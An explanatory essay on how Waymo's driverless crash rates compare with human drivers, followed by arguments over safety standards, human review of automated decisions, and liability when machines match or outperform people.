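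The definition of a crash can reverse the result of a comparison with human drivers. Since 2021 NHTSA has required operators to report their crashes under a standing order, which until June 2025 covered almost any physical contact. Human crashes usually enter the statistics only if the police write a report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024. Counting them all gives 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate of 4.06. The researchers then read the description of each incident and kept the 64 they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

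People also fail to report many crashes that they should. According to a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit each city. The company makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

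Researchers also have to compare crash rates on similar roads. Both Waymo and the IIHS leave out freeways, where the taxis have driven little. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by how much its cars drive in each part of a city.

Most of these comparisons include crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. A car that brakes abruptly can cause someone else to hit it, and the human figures also include blameless drivers, so counting all crashes on both sides is the safer method.

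### Waymo's studies and the latest figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. It compared crash rates for 11 types of crash and at several levels of severity, including any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The study passed peer review, but Waymo's researchers carried it out, and Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash reports. The human figures came from state records.

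Waymo has kept updating the results with the same basic method. The counts below are calculated from the reductions it has published for the period up to June 2026. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not mistakes in the adjustments.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
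| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. They were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. The gap was proportionally much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

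A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over about 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general. Because some of that advantage might come from Waymo's cars being newer, the study also compared them with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

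These were liability claims, which people bring when they hold the other side responsible, so they leave out many crashes that Waymo's cars did not cause. They also don't depend on what people tell the police. But outsiders would find the study harder to repeat, because insurers' records are less widely available than police data.

### What outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues work for an institute funded by American car insurers and had no part in Waymo's own studies. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on how to classify each incident; otherwise, all three discussed it. When they were unsure whether a crash was reportable, they counted it, which worked against Waymo. They estimated a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

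Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, although the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. The researchers thought the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury-crash rate there 84% below the human rate.

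Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weaker San Francisco result might reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report. The choice of human baseline probably matters more. The next table compares the two teams' human baselines, in injury crashes per million miles, after applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS figures.

| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo |
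|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two estimates of the human crash rate match closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times the corrected IIHS figure. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets where its taxis drive most. Waymo's choice is a better match in principle. It also strongly affects the overall result, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers.

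With the corrected IIHS rate for San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes everywhere would lower it to 57%. Even under these deliberately harsh assumptions, Waymo's injury crash rate would be well below the human rate.

Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, but it would have been roughly 74% if the empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human crashes in how often somebody is injured. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by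 as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, because empty cars cannot explain a lower rate of violent impacts.

Both the IIHS and Jang had to rely on the operators' own accounts of their crashes. Jang used an AI model to identify the striking vehicle from these accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. An operator's wording can evidently mislead a reader, and the IIHS researchers worked from the same kind of text.

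Jang therefore used the points of contact to study rear-end crashes. Automated vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were rear-ended (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), whereas for human drivers the ratio was 1. The operators reported the points of contact too, but these leave less room for interpretation than a written account.

### Whether deaths can be compared yet

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles in its cities for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of the 272 million that a fleet would need to drive without a death to show parity with the average American driver. But that threshold is based on a national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads.

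The IIHS data allow a more local estimate. In the areas studied, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Waymo drove during the study. Waymo's cars were in none, but average drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

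At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Any fatal Waymo crashes are among its three crashes with a serious injury or death, except those for which the company could not obtain a police report. If at most one of the three was fatal, Waymo's rate would be significantly below the human rate. If two or three were, the difference could still be due to chance. The comparison should become clearer soon, because Waymo drove about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026 alone.

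### Conditions, remote help and software updates

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The cities in its comparison also have little snow. Waymo answers that its figures for human drivers come from the same places. This accounts for location but not time of day, because the human mileage is an annual average. The lack of adjustment for time of day could favour either side. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which may mean that the taxis do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

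Weather is a clearer advantage for Waymo, because a taxi company can take its cars off the road when conditions are bad. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after its vehicles had trouble with flooding. Many people have to drive home in such weather, and their crashes count towards the human rate.

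Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote employee in confusing situations. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The crash record therefore reflects the whole service, including its staff. A company that ran the same software with fewer or less experienced assistants might have more crashes.

Crash rates omit failures that don't cause a collision. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today. Such a delay could lead to a death without any collision. Crash rates also omit Waymo's failures to stop for school buses, which led to no reported collisions.

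Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles, not "a single viral video". That is reasonable when the video shows an ordinary crash, which the data already include, but less so for the school-bus failures, which would affect the crash rate only after a car had hit a child.

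Another concern is that the current version of the software did not drive most of the 271.3 million miles. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that safety researchers routinely combine different versions of a technology. There is no sign in Waymo's figures that the older miles make the newer software look safer than it is. In an earlier set of 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 34 crashes that set off an airbag, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million miles, they were in 46, or 0.23 per million. Some of that drop may come from changes in the mix of cities or in the way Waymo counts crashes.

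A bad update could still go unnoticed for a while. If an update doubled the rate of airbag crashes, Waymo would have to drive about 50 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm. At its pace in early 2026, that would take three months, although the doubled rate would still be about 70% below the human rate.

### Cruise, Tesla and what outsiders can check

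Waymo's results do not apply to other companies. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 14.1 crashes per million miles there for driverless Waymo cars, compared with 58.6 during Cruise's pilot service and 63.9 after its full launch. These figures include very minor contacts and cover only about 1 million Waymo miles and 750,000 Cruise miles, but a fourfold difference is too large to be due to chance.

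In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. NHTSA later settled with the company, through a consent order, over its failure to report the crash fully. The case shows how much the federal crash file depends on companies' honesty, since a reader may be unable to tell that a report is incomplete.

Tesla's best-known safety comparisons report miles driven per crash for its driver-assistance software and a supervising driver together. Without a breakdown of those miles by city and road type, nobody outside the company can compare them with human driving in the same conditions.

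Miles per crash is also a confusing unit, because equal increases in it don't mean equal reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the rate by half, but going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by a quarter.

Waymo publishes its mileage for each small area and the federal report number of every crash it counts, so an outsider who distrusts the San Francisco baseline can replace it and recalculate the result. But Waymo publishes this data voluntarily. American rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most other companies.

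In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, bringing it closer to what police record for human drivers. Researchers now have fewer trivial incidents to sort through, but a fall in reports after that date does not show that the vehicles improved. Companies may still redact parts of their accounts. Teoh and colleagues, who found some accounts redacted entirely, want operators to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising.

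Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that vehicles have. Jang did this with 2,450 incidents reported up to August 2026, but compared only those from 2021 to 2024 with human drivers' crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers'. A fleet could have this pattern and still crash more often overall than human drivers do.

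Jang also found that towing, a common sign of a serious crash, is a poor indicator for robotaxis. In 791 incidents a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle, and in 159 it took the other vehicle. Operators often tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight.

### Average drivers and careful drivers

In the cities where it operates, Waymo has shown that it crashes less often than the average human driver. Two teams using different methods found this, and even under the harshest assumptions above, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is less than half the human rate.

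Waymo does not publish a crash-rate comparison with careful drivers, because nobody records their mileage separately. The earlier estimate from American figures put a careful driver's death rate at between a third and 70% of the average. If the same range applied to all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate, at 32% of the average, would be less than half a careful driver's at the top of the range and about equal to it at the bottom. The IIHS interval reaches 40% of the average, so Waymo's rate could be a fifth higher than that of the safest careful drivers.

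Waymo's record on serious injuries is stronger. Its rate is 5% of the average, and the upper end of the interval, 15%, is less than half the rate of the most careful driver in that range. On this evidence, Waymo's cars are probably safer than careful drivers at avoiding serious injuries on these streets, but this judgement is based on only three crashes and on Waymo's own adjustments. The standard in British law also covers more than injuries, since careful driving includes things like stopping for a school bus.

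## Whether matching people should be enough

Tests and crash records can show that a machine does a job as well as people do. Whether it should then replace them depends on what would be lost by waiting for a better machine, and on what people contribute besides a correct answer.

### The cost of waiting

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves make the best-known argument for accepting cars that drive only slightly better than people. They compare selling automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the choice with two American scenarios.

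| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than average | Nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios, and waiting did not save lives in the long term in any of them. But the scenarios are not 500 pieces of evidence, because RAND's model calculates deaths from whatever the user assumes about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve.

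Slightly safer cars save few lives at first. If 40,000 people die on the roads each year, cars that are 10% safer and cover 1% of miles prevent about 40 deaths a year. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles prevent about 28,800. Launching a year later would result in only about 40 more deaths in that year. But if it pushed every later stage back by a year, it would eventually result in about 28,800 more deaths. The length of the delay matters much more than how safe the first cars are.

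The late scenario has a delay of 20 years. Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve mainly by driving many miles on public roads, and thought rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible. Waymo seems to have improved rapidly without widespread use. The Department for Transport cites an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, which is about as far as Americans together drive in nine minutes. Waymo also learned from test drives and simulation, and its record covers only a few cities. Still, a regulator that had insisted on cars 75% safer than average might have delayed Waymo by a few years rather than 20.

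This weakens RAND's estimate of the deaths caused by waiting more than it weakens RAND's conclusion. In RAND's model, waiting led to about as many deaths as an early launch, even with rapid improvement. Waymo could not have built its record if regulators had banned driverless cars until someone proved them nearly perfect. Its experience supports starting with small fleets and expanding them as the evidence grows.

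RAND's model also leaves out public anger. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". So far, no crash has halted the whole industry. Cruise stopped its driverless service in the same month that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles.

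RAND did not test the British standard directly. On the rough estimate given earlier, a careful driver's death rate is 30% to 67% below average, so a car that was 10% safer than average would not meet that standard. Total deaths can also fall while the risk rises for some people. In the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence, many respondents wanted automated vehicles to improve safety for every group of road users, not only on average.

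Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, which develops automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had not influenced the research.

### The case for a higher bar

The Law Commissions' three candidate standards would produce very different results. The easiest to meet and to measure is being safer than the average driver. The strictest is "as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident". Read literally, it would probably exclude Waymo, because the IIHS researchers thought its cars might have been mainly responsible for some of their crashes. No large fleet is likely to avoid every such crash, so a regulator would have to decide how many to allow. The third standard, the competent and careful driver, falls somewhere between the other two.

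Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The Commissions left the choice to the government. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

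The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Critics of the standard argued that it meant accepting the current number of deaths and serious injuries, and that it was unambitious for machines that never get distracted. They also expected the public to forgive a machine less readily than a person. One suggested alternative was to require vehicles to be ten times safer than human drivers.

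Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. The responses partly support this objection, because many of the behaviours people listed for a higher standard also appeared in their descriptions of careful and competent driving. But the responses provided no clear definition of careful and competent driving either, so the objection applies to both standards.

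Regulators can also set measurable requirements above human ability for particular situations. The EU's rule for cut-ins, for example, assumes that a vehicle starts braking after 0.1 seconds. Proving that a vehicle is much safer overall is harder. A fleet would have to drive about 2.7 billion miles without a death to show, from deaths alone, that it is ten times safer than the average American driver. That distance is ten times Waymo's total to June 2026.

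Some respondents warned that a higher standard would raise costs, keep out smaller companies and delay the vehicles, so RAND's argument about waiting applies here too. Others suggested reviewing the standard regularly. Vehicles that match careful human drivers could then enter service while the government raised the requirement for later ones. British law allows this because the minister can revise the safety principles. Manufacturers would face less certainty, but they already update their software throughout a vehicle's life.

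There is little evidence about what the public wants. The Department for Transport cites a DG Cities survey, *Safety first?*, which found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that making vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support.

In the 2026 workshops, support for the careful and competent standard rose once participants understood that it required better driving than average. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose number fell from 39 of 87 before the workshops to 14 of 84 afterwards. The Department for Transport's researchers stress that the participants did not represent the whole country.

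That support may be for a higher standard than the one in the Act. The researchers recommended describing careful and competent driving as the standard of "the very best drivers", but the law requires only care and competence. Someone who agreed to a car that drives as well as the best few per cent of drivers might object to one that is only careful and competent.

Some rural non-drivers rejected human driving as a benchmark. They compared driving with professions such as surgery and said automated systems should do better than people. An urban non-driver argued that automated systems should get the same leniency as people, because nobody bans all drivers after one accident. That argument is fair for an isolated mistake, but a regulator may have good reason to stop a whole fleet if its cars share a software fault.

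The workshops also suggest that a comparison with people would not be enough to win trust. Of the 84 participants, 35 said the evidence they would trust most was independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants distrusted information from manufacturers, who often supply the comparisons. Some expected to want less proof once the vehicles were familiar, as people do with aeroplanes.

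### What a score leaves out

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the mistake was discovered only when a person took the trouble to check the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells her case as a powerful example of what people fear from automated decisions. Taylor had information the system lacked, and she needed someone who would listen. Even a system that made fewer errors than human officials would have left her without help if nobody could correct it.

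European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to some decisions made "solely" by automated means. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, describes three versions of such a right. The first lets people contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, the second lets them opt out beforehand, and the third bars machines from making certain decisions. The request to let deaf callers switch to a human captioner is close to the second. The paper reports that the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States, among others, have endorsed some form of the right, although an endorsement in an ethics guideline is much weaker than a right that a court will enforce.

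Huq examines government decisions about individuals and finds no general justification for the right. On prediction tasks, machines often make fewer mistakes than people, and human reviewers can add new ones. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Sentencing differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. Huq also cites research in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate.

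An invented example shows how a good reviewer can increase the number of errors. A program rejects 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes but also approves 10% of the 950 claims that the program had rightly rejected. There are now 105 wrong decisions instead of 50.

The value of human review depends on which mistakes it corrects and which it adds, not just how many, and a single accuracy score does not show this. In this example, the review got help to 40 people who were entitled to it but also led to 95 payments to people who were not. A government could reasonably think that worthwhile, because losing the rent money can do far more harm than an overpayment. In a criminal case, most people would likewise rather free a guilty defendant than convict an innocent one.

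Huq also questions whether people always treat others with more dignity than machines do. A hurried official may judge a welfare applicant harshly and in public, while a machine shows no contempt. Solove and Matsumi reply, in effect, that flawed human decisions do not justify automated ones. They argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees and would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element. This makes a strong case for human judges and a weaker one for human transcribers, who record what a witness said rather than decide what the witness deserves. By the same reasoning, a patient has a stronger claim to a human decision about treatment than to a human reading of a scan.

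Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The machine decision would have to come from a system that uses sound data, meets industry standards and respects privacy, equality and due process. This would help with faults that affect many people, but it would do less for someone like Taylor, whose problem was one wrong record. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge decisions in addition to rules for the whole system. A benefits office could provide both rights.

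The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that public preferences could shift towards decisions by AI. Preferences can also shift the other way. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, dropped a program that had been very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig had a far lower success rate.

### What the reviewer is for

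Laws that require human review often do not specify what the reviewer should contribute. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles a reviewer may have: correcting errors, keeping the service running when the machine fails, explaining a decision, protecting a person's dignity, taking responsibility, or slowing the process down. Parity tests mostly concern the first. Evidence that a machine is as accurate as a court reporter does not show that it can explain a disputed passage under questioning or take the blame for a false transcript.

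Some of these roles do not need a person. Transcription software could ask a witness to repeat an unclear answer if its designer built in that ability and the court allowed the interruption. A company can also pay compensation when its machine causes harm. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people who supervise AI to those who build it, because contracts and existing legal rules often protect the builders from it.

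Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the pair will combine the strengths of both. In practice, the person may have too little time or information, or may trust the machine. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system, including its design, the person's working conditions and the organisation around them.

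Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how a decision could be formally human but involve little human judgement. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that reads hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends a ruling, which a human referee then signs or revises. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. At that pace, a referee could sign more than 90 rulings in an eight-hour day but could hardly read the evidence behind them.

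The referee could still get the blame for a bad ruling. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that such arrangements can make people scapegoats for failures outside their control, and criticises British and EU law for relying on forms of human involvement that may not achieve their purpose. A law meant to make the reviewer responsible would need to provide enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to disagree. Meeting those conditions would remove much of Nevada's saving.

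### When parity becomes a duty

A rule that permits a machine can also push companies to use it. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposes judging a computer that takes over a person's job by the negligence test for people, which asks what a reasonable person would have done. Product-liability law can be stricter, so this change would give companies a reason to automate once their machines were safer than people. Someone injured by a mistake that a reasonable person could also have made might then get nothing, although the company could afford to pay. Abbott replies that the same victim would often get nothing from a careful human driver, and that safer machines would injure fewer people.

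Abbott goes further and proposes that, once computers are clearly safer than people, courts should judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done. A driver could then be liable for a crash that software would have avoided, even if they braked as quickly as any careful person would. People could still drive, but they would have to pay for harm that nobody now considers their fault.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs outperform doctors*, foresee a similar change in medicine but worry about its consequences. They argue that once software is demonstrably better at diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use it. Hospitals would then have less reason to also pay for human diagnosis. In a specialty such as radiology, salaries might fall first, and students who care about pay would choose other fields. In the long run, demand for radiologists could shrink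 to almost nothing.

The software could also get worse. If most diagnoses in medical records came from machines, later systems would learn from those diagnoses, and fewer doctors would be able to spot a mistake that had spread through the data. Froomkin and colleagues therefore want to change malpractice law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors who only approve the software's answers would not keep much of their skill, so hospitals might have to set aside some cases for them to read unaided.

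According to a commentary published by Equitable Growth, the danger is distant because doctors still judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. The risk also varies between tasks. Biopsies and cancer registries can show that a program was wrong about a tumour even if no radiologist looked at the scan. Translation has no such check, so if skilled translators left the profession, it would become harder to find anyone who could tell whether a fluent translation was correct.

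Parity alone should not create the duty that Froomkin and colleagues predict. If a program and a radiologist are equally good, it is hard to call a hospital negligent for using either, though the hospital may choose the program because it is cheaper. In the MASAI mammography trial, radiologists found more cancers with help from the software, which did not replace them. A court that relied on the trial would therefore have more reason to impose a duty to use both than a duty to use the software alone.

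Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better statistics alone should not decide legal responsibility. A program can do better overall and still systematically harm a minority group. Berz would also consider whether the institution had validated the program and whether anyone could explain its results. If a hospital or company fails to keep or disclose information it controls, a court could draw conclusions against it.

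Validation is the more useful of Berz's two tests. Radiologists cannot always explain why a shadow looks wrong to them, and a strict demand for explanations could exclude a program that finds more cancers. A hospital can always check how a program performs on its own scanners and patients, including the groups the program might serve badly, and keep the results for a court to see.
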